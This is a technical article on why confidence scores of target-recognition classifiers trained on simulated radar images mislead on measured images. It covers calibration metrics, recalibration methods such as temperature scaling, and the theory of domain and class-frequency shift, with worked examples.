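# Confidence of target classifiers trained on simulated sensor images and used on measured ones

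## Simulated training images and what a confidence score means

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds targets, such as military vehicles, or identifies their type in images from a radar, an infrared sensor or an ordinary camera. The type is usually identified by a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. For each new image, the classifier returns one class and a number between 0 and 1, called its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to that class. An analyst may use the confidence to decide which images to check first, and other software may combine it with evidence from a second sensor. Both uses require the confidence to roughly match how often the classifier is right.

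Classifiers for military vehicles are often trained on simulated images, which a computer calculates from a model of the target, the scene and the sensor. Many papers call these images synthetic. In use, the classifier receives measured images, which are recorded by a real sensor. It is usually less accurate on these, and a separate problem is that its confidence may not match its accuracy. A classifier that is right 62% of the time can still be useful if it reports about 62% confidence, but if it reports 83%, people will rely on it more than they should.

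### Why labelled target images are scarce

Much of the research concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines the echoes that a moving antenna receives along its flight path into one image. SAR works at night and through cloud, and metal vehicles stand out in its images. Collecting these images is expensive because the radar has to be flown on an aircraft. The field's standard dataset, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), dates from the 1990s. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, an article on a collection of matched simulated and measured radar images, gives the cost of collection as the likely reason why MSTAR is so old.

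Collecting measured images also requires access to the vehicle. Nine of the ten MSTAR types are Soviet designs, including the T-72 tank, but an army that wants to recognise a newer foreign tank can seldom borrow one for a week of measurements. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* that in many cases no measured images of the target may exist.

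Even when the vehicle is available, it has to be imaged from many angles. Richards (2020), in *Multinomial Pattern Matching*, a set of slides from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, notes that optical images stay stable over wide changes of angle, while radar images change strongly over small ones. A tank that looks much the same in photographs from 25° and 28° may therefore look different in radar. For this reason, Camus and colleagues simulated each of ten vehicles at 720 compass directions and three downward viewing angles, for a total of 21,600 images. Thirty variants of the ground under the vehicle raised the total to 648,000, but each vehicle still had only one fixed configuration. In practice, turrets turn, doors open, crews add and remove fuel tanks, and each radar has its own frequency, resolution and noise, so no flight programme could cover all the combinations. Richards lists as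 a requirement that target recognition software "must be trainable with almost no real data".

The shortage of measured images has eased for civilian vehicles. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, released 194,324 measured radar images of 40 vehicle types, compared with 14,557 images of ten types in MSTAR. The team, from China's National University of Defense Technology, spent nearly two years on the project and used a drone to carry the radar over vehicles in a city, a factory site, woodland, bare soil and sandstone. All 40 types are civilian cars, buses, trucks and special-purpose vehicles, so the shortage has changed little for targets such as foreign tanks. The vehicles were also imaged from fewer directions, every 5° in the city and every 30° in the other scenes, while MSTAR has images from nearly every degree. By Liu and colleagues' count, more than half of the studies on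 radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR.

### From a CAD model to a radar image

A simulated radar image begins with a CAD model, a three-dimensional computer drawing whose surface is made of small flat facets. The engineer assigns each facet a material with a known reflectivity and places the model on a ground surface. A ray-tracing program then sends a dense grid of rays from the virtual antenna towards the scene and follows them as they bounce between hull, turret and ground. In Salsa, the simulator that Camus and colleagues used, the rays travel and reflect according to geometrical optics, as light does off a mirror. A second approximation, physical optics, gives the strength and phase of the field that the last facet sends back. The sum of these returns is the simulated echo of one radar pulse. The full procedure repeats the calculation for each of the hundreds or thousands of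 pulses along the flight path, then turns the echoes into a picture with an image-formation algorithm of the kind used for real radar.

Camus and colleagues generated their training images with Salsa, which traced the rays only once per image, from the middle of the flight segment, and wrote the returns directly into the image grid. A further step added the resolution, side lobes and thermal noise of the real sensor. This simplified method let one graphics card produce the 21,600 images in about seven minutes, but the images lack effects that come from the antenna's movement, such as shadows that shift gradually during the pass and blur from imperfect focusing.

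The simulated scene is also simplified. In the simulated half of SAMPLE, the ground is flat and empty, with a statistically rough surface, while real ground is uneven and has rocks and plants. Real vehicles have dents and dirt, and differ slightly from one another even when new. To reduce the mismatch between real and simulated vehicles, SAMPLE's creators moved doors and hatches on the CAD models to match photographs taken during the original flights, because at a radar wavelength of about 3 cm even small equipment alters the echo. This is possible only when someone has photographed the exact vehicle that the radar will see. Camus and colleagues instead used ready-made models from the internet, one per vehicle type, and gave them generic materials, which is closer to what an operational user could do.

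The choice of simulator matters too. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) ran the same CAD models and materials through Salsa and MOCEM, an older French program that searches the CAD model for shapes known to dominate radar echoes, such as plates and corners. They compared the results with a measured image of a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle. The background and noise matched so well that it was difficult to tell simulated from measured by eye. The vehicle itself differed, with MOCEM closer to the measurement in some areas and Salsa in others. A realistic appearance is therefore weak evidence that a simulated image is good enough for training, since the remaining errors are in the part of the image that a classifier should use.

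### Confidence and calibration

Long before neural networks took over target recognition, Richards, Bow and Bray argued in *An informative confidence metric for ATR* (2003) that every target declaration in a radar image should come with a reliability estimate, and complained that the field had mostly ignored this need. Richards repeated the complaint in a 2023 Sandia report, *Confidence Assessment for Automatic Target Recognition*, calling confidence assessment an "often-neglected" function. He blamed this partly on the difficulty of the calculation and partly on a lack of careful thought about what confidence should represent.

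In a neural network the number comes about as follows. For each of the $C$ classes it knows, the network computes a raw score $z_k$, also called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the largest of them is the confidence:

$$\hat p = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

Because the probabilities must add up to 1 over the known classes, the classifier also assigns one of those classes, with a confidence, to a vehicle of some other type (a confuser). Nothing in the formula ensures that $\hat p$ matches how often the classifier is right.

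Calibration is that missing tie. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat p = p) = p$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class and $Y$ the true one. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. A classifier whose confidence exceeds its accuracy is overconfident; in the opposite case it is underconfident. The probability in the definition refers to a population of images, so calibration belongs to a classifier and a population together. The same network can be well calibrated on simulated images and badly overconfident on measured ones, without any change in its weights.

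Classifiers can be overconfident even when they are trained without simulated data. Guo and colleagues found overconfidence in the large networks of 2017 when they were tested on the same kind of photographs they were trained on, and attributed it partly to the training objective. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can lower the loss further only by raising the network's confidence. A shift from simulated to measured images can add to this overconfidence.

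The usual picture of the problem is a reliability diagram. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. Perfect calibration gives the diagonal, and overconfidence gives points below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of them,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

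Here $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of correct predictions in a bin and $\mathrm{conf}$ the average confidence.

Take an invented classifier that separates tanks from trucks and gives only two confidence values on 100 measured images:

| Confidence | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of images × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

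The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21. The classifier is correct on 62 of 100 images, but its average confidence is 83%. When its confidence is 0.65, it is correct no more than half the time.

The value of ECE depends on how the scores are binned. *Receiver operating characteristic and confidence error metrics* (Parker, Gustafson and Ross, 2005) had already described this problem in a similar measure for target recognition systems, whose value shifted with bin size. ECE is also noisy when there are few measured images. With 60 images in a bin, an accuracy of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06, so a small difference in ECE between two methods may be due to chance. Finally, a classifier can have a low ECE even if its scores don't separate reliable predictions from guesses. If the classifier in the table reported 0.62 for every image, its ECE would be zero, but an analyst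 could not use the scores to decide which predictions to trust more.

Two other scores guard against that last failure. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. For two classes, with $c_i = 1$ when prediction $i$ is correct and 0 when it is wrong, it is

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat p_i - c_i)^2$$

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) explains that the Brier score splits into parts, one of which is calibration error. In the example, the Brier score is 0.273, of which 0.047 is calibration error. The other 0.226 would remain even if the classifier reported the true rates of its two groups, 0.70 and 0.50. Reporting 0.62 for both groups would give a slightly worse score of 0.236.

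Log loss, or negative log likelihood, uses the probability $p_i(y_i)$ that the classifier gave to the true class of image $i$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i)$$

It penalizes confident errors most heavily. In the example it is 0.86, and the 18 errors made at confidence 0.95 account for nearly two thirds of that. Replacing the reported rates with the true ones lowers it to 0.64. Both scores depend on calibration and on the ability to tell classes apart, so a lower value alone doesn't show that calibration improved. *Confidence Calibration Metrics*, a December 2023 Sandia survey by Hagopian, Plackowski and colleagues, covers many more measures.

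Calibration also does not measure the uncertainty in the confidence estimate itself. Ries, Baiyasi and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems*, trained small networks to find green discs in a simulated aerial scene with 211 spectral bands, and used five methods to put uncertainty intervals on the predictions. They counted the pixels whose interval for the probability of a target lay entirely above 0.8 or entirely below 0.2, which a system might classify without an analyst. The share of such pixels ranged from 27% to 81% depending on the method. In a second test, with known true probabilities, one method had an ECE close to that of the best method even though its intervals failed to contain the true probability far too often. Most studies of simulated training data that measure confidence report ECE or a related metric,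 and do not report this further uncertainty.

### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a trained network's confidence scores without changing the network. It applies a function fitted on a calibration set (labelled images that the developer kept out of training).

Temperature scaling divides all raw scores by one fitted number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j/T}}$$

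A $T$ above 1 lowers every confidence, and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The order of the classes does not change, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same. The developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set. For the tank-and-truck classifier, fitting on the 100 measured images gives a $T$ of about 3.6. Confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.69 in one group and from 0.65 to 0.54 in the other, and ECE falls from 0.21 to 0.02. ECE does not reach zero because a single $T$ cannot make confidence exactly match accuracy in both groups.

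Platt scaling, which is older, has two fitted numbers. For two classes it replaces the probability of the positive class by

$$\hat q = \sigma(az + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $z$ is the raw score for that class. Temperature scaling is the case $a = 1/T$, $b = 0$. The extra term $b$ lets the correction favour one class, which can move some predictions across the threshold.

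Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function $f$, without assuming a formula for it, by minimising $\sum_i (f(\hat p_i) - y_i)^2$, where $y_i$ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. It can correct any distortion that keeps the scores in order, but according to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) it overfits more easily, and *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) also warns that it has greater variance on small calibration sets. Applied to the example, it would return exactly 0.70 and 0.50. The ECE on those 100 images would then be zero, but finding out how much of that was due to chance would require testing on new images.

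Guo and colleagues compared such methods on ordinary photographs. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, ECE was 16.5% before any correction. With 5,000 images to fit on, isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0% and temperature scaling to 1.3%. A much more flexible method, which fits a matrix of numbers, raised it to 25.5%. This is a reason for a developer with a handful of measured images of each vehicle to try the single temperature first.

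Guo and colleagues state that their results assume training, calibration and test images from the same distribution. A developer with only simulated images cannot meet this condition. Suppose the tank-and-truck classifier had given the same confidences on 100 simulated images and been right on 57 of the 60 and 26 of the 40. It would be perfectly calibrated on those images, so the fitted temperature would be 1. The correction would then change nothing, and the ECE on the measured images would still be 0.21.

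Real cases are rarely this simple, and it takes theory and experiment to determine how much of a correction fitted on simulated images, if any, carries over to measured ones. The same doubt applies to prediction sets, which are lists of classes built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, because their threshold also comes from a calibration set. For a developer who has some measured images, the other question is how many it takes to bring confidence back into line with accuracy, and whether they help more in the training set or the calibration set.

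## Theory: why a correction fitted on simulated images can fail on measured ones

A recalibration works from the network's scores alone, so it treats a simulated and a measured image with the same scores alike. It can suit both only if a given confidence goes with the same accuracy in both kinds of image:

$$P_{\mathrm{sim}}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat p = p) = P_{\mathrm{meas}}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat p = p)$$

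for every value $p$ that occurs among the measured images. This is the condition for transfer. A temperature acts on all $C$ raw scores at once, so with more than two classes $\hat p$ has to be the confidence after the correction.

The condition allows overall accuracy to fall. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of images with confidence 0.95 and on 65% of images with confidence 0.65, whether the images are simulated or measured. If nine in ten simulated images get the higher confidence and nine in ten measured images get the lower one, accuracy and average confidence both drop from 92% to 68%, and the classifier stays perfectly calibrated. Calibration fails when accuracy falls without a matching fall in confidence.

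### Why the condition can fail

Work on changed data often assumes covariate shift, meaning that the images change but the link from image to class does not. Under this assumption, a simulated image and a measured image with identical pixels would be equally likely to show a T-72. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that this is not enough to ensure that a correction fitted on simulated images works on measured ones.

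Their argument is short. Let $X$ be the whole image and $a(X) = P(\hat Y = Y \mid X)$ the probability that the classifier's answer for that image is right. The network is fixed, so the image determines both the predicted class and the confidence. By the law of total probability,

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat p = p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[a(X) \mid \hat p = p\bigr]$$

Under covariate shift, $a$ is the same function for simulated and measured images, but its average over the images with confidence $p$ may differ because the mix of those images may differ. The condition for transfer holds exactly when the two averages agree at every confidence level.

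An invented case shows how they can disagree. A classifier gives confidence 0.90 to two sorts of image, vehicles in the open and vehicles partly hidden by trees:

| Images with confidence 0.90 | Accuracy | Share of simulated images | Share of measured images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the open | 0.98 | 80% | 30% |
| Vehicle partly hidden | 0.58 | 20% | 70% |

The classifier gives the same confidence, 0.90, to two sorts of image, even though the images contain enough information to distinguish them. Its accuracy is 0.98 on the first sort and 0.58 on the second. The first sort makes up 80% of the simulated images, so overall accuracy on them is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90 and the confidence is perfectly calibrated. The first sort makes up only 30% of the measured images, so overall accuracy falls to 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.58 = 0.70, although accuracy on each sort is unchanged.

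*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) gives the general result for two classes. Suppose the probability of each class given the image stays the same when the mixture of images changes. The probability given a summary of the image, such as a score, then also stays the same for every new mixture if and only if the summary keeps all the information in the image about the class. The true class probability is such a summary, and so is any strictly increasing function of it. If a score loses some of that information, the probability given the score changes for at least one new mixture, although it may happen to stay the same for others. The result covers only new mixtures made of images that could also have occurred in the old one. Within that limit, a network that had learned the true class probability for every image would need no correction on simulated or measured images.

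A correction can still work when the images change, as Dong and colleagues show with a constructed example. Their "image" is a single number $x$, centred on −0.5 in the first population and on 0.5 in the second. Both the reported probability and the true one depend only on the distance of $x$ from zero. A reported probability of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a true rate of 0.50 in both populations, and a correction fitted on either would also work on the other.

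In a less symmetrical case, the error can also be underconfidence. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, drew two overlapping clouds of points with the same class probability at each position. They trained a small network on the first cloud and fitted an isotonic regression correction on the same cloud. There, 70% to 80% of the points with a corrected probability of 0.7 to 0.8 were positive, as they should be, but in the second cloud nearly all such points were positive. Across the whole second cloud, the corrected probabilities could be further from the truth than the uncorrected ones.

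Theory of this kind shows that a correction can fail, but not by how much. Results from Dong and colleagues on ordinary pictures give a rough idea. They calibrated a network on photographs in 1,000 classes and obtained an ECE of 1.5% on photographs and 55.8% on sketches of the same classes. A second network, calibrated on paintings, cartoons and sketches, had an ECE of 3.8% on those and 22.3% on photographs. These figures can't be applied to the change from simulated to measured radar images, but in both cases the ECE was high on the new domain despite being low on the one used for calibration.

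Even covariate shift is an optimistic assumption for simulated target images. Simulators make errors in the vehicle's own echo, as the comparison of Salsa and MOCEM with a measured BMP-2 showed. A pattern of bright points that a simulator produces for one vehicle might therefore belong to another vehicle in a measured image. The relation between image and class would then have changed as well, which Tasche lists separately as concept shift, and much less can be concluded from theory in that case.

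### A temperature fitted on simulated images

The failure is easiest to follow in a hypothetical two-class model, tank or truck, whose raw scores differ by 2 on every image. Its confidence is always $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. It is right on 99% of simulated images and 62% of measured ones.

If the accuracy on the calibration set is $a$, the log loss at temperature $T$ is

$$L(T) = -a \log \sigma(2/T) - (1-a)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(2/T)\bigr)$$

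This is lowest where the corrected confidence equals the accuracy, $\sigma(2/T) = a$, which gives

$$T = \frac{2}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}$$

Fitting on the simulated images gives $T = 2/\ln 99 = 0.44$, which raises confidence. Fitting on the measured images gives $T = 2/\ln(0.62/0.38) = 4.1$, which lowers it.

| Temperature fitted on | $T$ | Confidence | ECE, simulated | ECE, measured | Log loss, measured |
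|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| Simulated images | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| Measured images | 4.1 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.66 |

The original model was underconfident on simulated images, so a correction fitted on them rightly raised its confidence there. On measured images, the corrected model's confidence is 0.99 when its true probability of being correct is 0.62. The correction raised ECE on these images from 0.26 to 0.37 and doubled the log loss, so leaving the model uncorrected would have been better. A check on fresh simulated images would not have revealed the problem, because the ECE there is zero.

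In this model, a fit on simulated images helps on measured ones only if the simulated accuracy is below the original confidence of 0.88. If the classifier had been right on only 80% of the simulated images, the fit would have given $T = 1.44$ and a confidence of 0.80, and the ECE on measured images would have fallen from 0.26 to 0.18. The correction for measured images gets worse as the simulated images get easier. Fitting on equal numbers of simulated and measured images would also give a confidence of about 0.80, which is too low for the simulated images and too high for the measured ones.

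In a real network the margins vary from image to image, but a single temperature still depends on the calibration labels through very little. Guo and colleagues show this in a derivation of temperature scaling from entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Temperature scaling yields the most spread-out probabilities that satisfy one constraint:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^{(y_i)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{C} z_i^{(k)}\, q_i^{(k)}$$

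Here $z_i^{(k)}$ is the raw score of class $k$ for image $i$, $q_i^{(k)}$ is the corrected probability, and $y_i$ is the true class. The left side is the total score that the network gave to the true classes, and only this side depends on the labels. In the two-class model, with scores of 2 and 0, the average true-class score is 1.98 per simulated image and 1.24 per measured image, so a correction fitted on simulated images uses 1.98.

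*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) states the same property in terms of loss. At the best temperature, the observed log loss equals the log loss expected under the model's own probabilities. In the example, the probabilities after fitting on simulated images imply a loss of 0.056 per image, but the observed loss on measured images is 1.76, about 30 times as much.

### When every simulated image is classified correctly

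If the classifier makes no errors on the calibration set, the formula for $T$ has no positive solution. In the two-class model, the log loss becomes $\ln(1 + e^{-2/T})$. It is 0.127 at $T = 1$, 0.018 at $T = 0.5$ and about two billionths at $T = 0.1$, while confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.98 and then to almost 1. Lowering $T$ always reduces the loss, so the value the developer gets depends on where the fitting program stops.

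The same happens with any number of classes. For a correctly classified image the loss is

$$\ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{-(z_y - z_k)/T}\Bigr)$$

If the classifier gets every image right, the true class always has the highest score, so every difference $z_y - z_k$ is positive and every term of the sum shrinks as $T$ falls. Mattei and Loureiro prove this, and also prove that one misclassified image is enough to give the loss a single lowest point at a temperature above zero. With one error in 10,000 images, the two-class model still gets a low temperature, $T = 0.22$, and a confidence of 0.9999.

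Mattei and Loureiro think that a perfect score usually means the calibration set is too small, in which case more images would reveal some errors. But simulated images can also produce a perfect score because they come from the same CAD models and simulator as the training images. Ten times as many may then be just as easy to classify, and the fitted temperature would still be low.

One proposed remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that recalibration can never raise confidence. In the example, this leaves the model's confidence at 0.88, which is still far above 0.62 but no higher than before recalibration. This seems a sensible default for a developer who has only simulated calibration images, although a model that is underconfident on measured images will stay underconfident.

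Another remedy is to smooth the labels slightly. One version adds an imagined correct answer and an imagined wrong one to the count. With 200 correct answers out of 200, this gives an accuracy of 201/202 and $T = 0.38$. The temperature no longer falls to zero, but confidence still rises to 0.995. Replacing log loss with a rule that matches average confidence to accuracy, which Mattei and Loureiro also discuss, doesn't help either, because an accuracy of 100% requires an average confidence of 1.

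### A lower bound on the error

A developer can tell something about calibration on measured images from two averages. Since the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr| = |\mathrm{acc} - \mathrm{conf}|$$

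where $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ on the right are the accuracy and average confidence over all images. ECE is at least the difference between them. In the earlier tank-and-truck table the difference was 0.83 − 0.62 = 0.21, exactly the ECE, because the classifier was overconfident in both groups. If it had been overconfident in one and underconfident in the other, the two errors would have partly cancelled in the average and ECE would have been higher than the bound.

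The bound does not depend on the choice of bins. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that sorting confidence into bins can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it, and with a single bin the measured error is the difference of averages. The reduction can be large. In one of the book's examples, the error measured with two bins is close to zero while the true error is 0.5.

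Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, turn the bound into a statement about transfer. Write $a$ for accuracy and $c$ for average confidence after the correction. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\mathrm{meas}} \;\ge\; |a_{\mathrm{meas}} - a_{\mathrm{sim}}| - |c_{\mathrm{meas}} - c_{\mathrm{sim}}| - |a_{\mathrm{sim}} - c_{\mathrm{sim}}|$$

The last term is zero when the correction fits the simulated images on average. The lower bound on ECE is then the drop in accuracy minus the drop in average confidence. In the two-class model, accuracy drops by 0.37 and average confidence does not change, so ECE is at least 0.37. If average confidence had fallen from 0.99 to 0.85 on the measured images, ECE would still be at least 0.23. Many recognition studies report accuracy on both kinds of image but no calibration metric. For those studies, the inequality gives how far average confidence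 must have fallen if the classifier was to stay calibrated.

The bound is only a lower bound, so ECE can be large even when the bound is zero. Suppose half the images have confidence 0.9 and half 0.6, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated on simulated images. On measured images it is right on 60% of the first half and 90% of the second. Accuracy and average confidence are both 75% on simulated and measured images alike, so the bound is zero, but ECE on the measured images is 0.30. Afrin and Shihab prove that two new populations can have the same scores and the same change in accuracy, while the same correction has an error of 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second. A small drop in accuracy is therefore no evidence that a correction still works on measured images.

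The bound is also uncertain when there are few labelled images, so Afrin and Shihab subtract a safety margin that holds for any distribution of scores. For a single correction, fixed in advance and tested at the 95% level on 10,000 simulated and 100 measured images, their formula gives a margin of 0.38, slightly more than the example's entire bound of 0.37. With 400 measured images the margin falls to 0.22, and the developer can be confident that ECE is at least 0.15. The method is very cautious. The ordinary standard error of an accuracy of 62% on 100 images is only about 0.05, so in practice the developer would need far fewer than 400 images to know that something was wrong.

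Afrin and Shihab tested the approach on language models that grade other models' answers, a task very different from classifying radar targets. Even with 1,024 labelled cases from the new domain, the test detected only 13% of the failures it was meant to find. Fitting a temperature directly on 16 labelled cases was more useful.

Labels cost money, so a developer may have measured images whose vehicles nobody has identified. These images alone can't show whether the classifier's confidence is accurate. Two populations could have identical images and identical scores, with the classifier always right in the first and right half the time in the second. Any procedure that doesn't use labels would report the same confidence for both. A report of 0.75 is off by 0.25 in each, and any other value is further off in one of them. Afrin and Shihab prove that this limit applies to every method that combines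 labelled source data with unlabelled target data, unless the method makes an assumption about how the two are related. Common assumptions are that only the class frequencies have changed, or that the change is a covariate shift.

### Different class frequencies

Simulated datasets are usually balanced, because a computer can produce as many images of one vehicle as of another. In the field, a particular type of vehicle may be rare. This difference in frequency makes the classifier's confidence wrong even if the simulated images of each vehicle are flawless.

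Suppose a classifier that separates one target type from all other vehicles is trained and calibrated on simulated images, half of which show the target. For some images it reports a target probability of 0.90. Because the simulated set is evenly split, this means that such images are nine times as common among targets as among other vehicles. For example, they might make up 9% of target images and 1% of the others. In the field, only 5% of vehicles are targets, so 1,000 vehicles include 50 targets and 950 others, which yield on average 4.5 and 9.5 such images. The correct probability in the field is therefore 4.5/14 = 0.32.

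The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives it by assuming that $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of images within each class, is the same in training and use. Solving for the new class probability gives

$$p_{\mathrm{field}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\dfrac{\pi_{\mathrm{field}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sim}}(y)}\, p_{\mathrm{sim}}(y \mid x)}{\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{C} \dfrac{\pi_{\mathrm{field}}(j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sim}}(j)}\, p_{\mathrm{sim}}(j \mid x)}$$

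where $\pi(y)$ is the frequency of class $y$. In the example the numerator is (0.05/0.5) × 0.90 = 0.09 and the other class contributes (0.95/0.5) × 0.10 = 0.19, so the result is again 0.09/0.28 = 0.32. The method became widely known through Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*.

The correction changes the predicted class as well as the confidence. "Other vehicle" is now more likely, with a probability of 0.68. Temperature scaling can't change the predicted class, but Platt scaling can, because in the two-class case the correction adds $\ln(0.05/0.95) = -2.94$ to the raw score, which changes the term $b$.

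A correction fitted on simulated images is still useful when only the class frequencies have changed. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that the best recalibration for the new population is then the old population's recalibration followed by a correction for class frequencies. If the images within each class keep their distribution, so do the scores computed from them. As Tasche points out, the assumption that only class frequencies change therefore also holds for the scores, which makes it more robust than covariate shift.

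For simulated and measured images, however, the assumption is that simulated images of a T-72 are distributed like measured ones, which is in doubt. If they are not, the error in the classifier's confidence carries through the formula into the corrected confidence. In the earlier two-class model, the simulated fit reports 0.99 when the true figure is 0.62. If it makes errors equally often on both classes, then at a field rate of 5% the formula turns 0.99 into 0.84, whereas it would turn 0.62 into 0.08.

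The field rate itself may be unknown. The usual estimate starts from the share $r$ of field images that the classifier labels as targets. If it labels a share $t$ of true targets and a share $f$ of other vehicles that way, then $r = t\pi + f(1-\pi)$, and the target rate is

$$\pi = \frac{r - f}{t - f}$$

On simulated images the model has $t = 0.99$ and $f = 0.01$. On measured images the true values are 0.62 and 0.38, so at a real target rate of 5% it labels 39.2% of the images as targets. With the simulated values, the formula gives a target rate of 39%. Nearly all of the images labeled as targets are errors caused by the switch to measured images.

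A developer who knows the true class rate must still choose how to adjust the probabilities to match it. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) examines several methods and shows that each implies its own assumption about what has changed. One simple method multiplies every probability by the same factor. If the average reported probability on the field images is 0.20 and the true rate is 5%, the factor is 0.25, and a reported 0.90 becomes 0.23. The formula from Bayes' theorem gives 0.32. Both methods can reproduce the 5% on average, so the developer needs knowledge from outside the data to choose between them.

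### Importance weighting

The second assumption, covariate shift, leads to a method that uses unlabelled measured images to decide which simulated images should count most in the fit. Each simulated calibration image gets a weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{meas}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{sim}}(x)}$$

An image that is common among measured images and rare among simulated ones counts for more, and one that hardly ever occurs in measured data counts for less. Writing $\ell$ for the loss of one prediction, Pampari and Ermon derive

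$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{meas}}\bigl[\ell(X,Y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{sim}}\bigl[w(X)\,\ell(X,Y)\bigr]$$

The proof multiplies and divides by $p_{\mathrm{sim}}(x)$ inside the integral and relies on $P(Y \mid X)$ being the same for simulated and measured images. A temperature that minimises the weighted log loss on simulated images therefore also minimises the log loss on measured ones, so fitting it requires no measured labels.

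This works for the hidden vehicles. Images of vehicles in the open get the weight 30/80 = 0.375, and those of partly hidden vehicles get 70/20 = 3.5. The weighted accuracy at confidence 0.90 is 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.58 = 0.70, which is the true accuracy on measured images.

Nobody knows the two densities for real images, so the weights have to be estimated. A common way is to train a second classifier to tell measured images from simulated ones. If it gives image $x$ the probability $d(x)$ of being measured, and a share $\rho$ of its training images were measured, then

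$$\hat w(x) = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)}$$

*Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that this kind of weighting leads to calibrated probabilities as the calibration set grows, provided the ratio is well defined and its estimate is accurate enough.

Both provisos are hard to meet with simulated target images. The identity requires that every image that can occur in measured data can also occur in simulated data. A simulator that puts all vehicles on flat, empty ground never produces a tank beside a boulder, so for a measured image with a boulder, $p_{\mathrm{sim}}(x)$ is zero and the ratio is undefined. The weighted loss leaves such images out. If half of the measured images are like this, the fit can at best be right for the other half.

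Where the two kinds of image overlap a little, the weights exist but a few of them dominate. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted images the set is worth:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example of the hidden vehicles, the effective sample size for 100 images is 39, which is a tolerable loss. But if ten of 10,000 simulated images look like measured ones and have a weight of 990 each, while the rest have a weight of 0.01, the effective sample size is about 10. The temperature then depends almost entirely on those ten images, and a different draw of the calibration set could give a very different value. More generally, Pampari and Ermon cite a bound showing that the variance of the weighted loss may be larger when the two distributions are further apart.

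Weighting also works only if some simulated images are misclassified. In the two-class model, 1% of them are. To lower the fitted confidence to 0.62, these images would have to carry 38% of the total weight, so each would need about 61 times the weight of a correctly classified image. If every simulated image is classified correctly, log loss falls as $T$ goes to 0 whatever positive weights are used.

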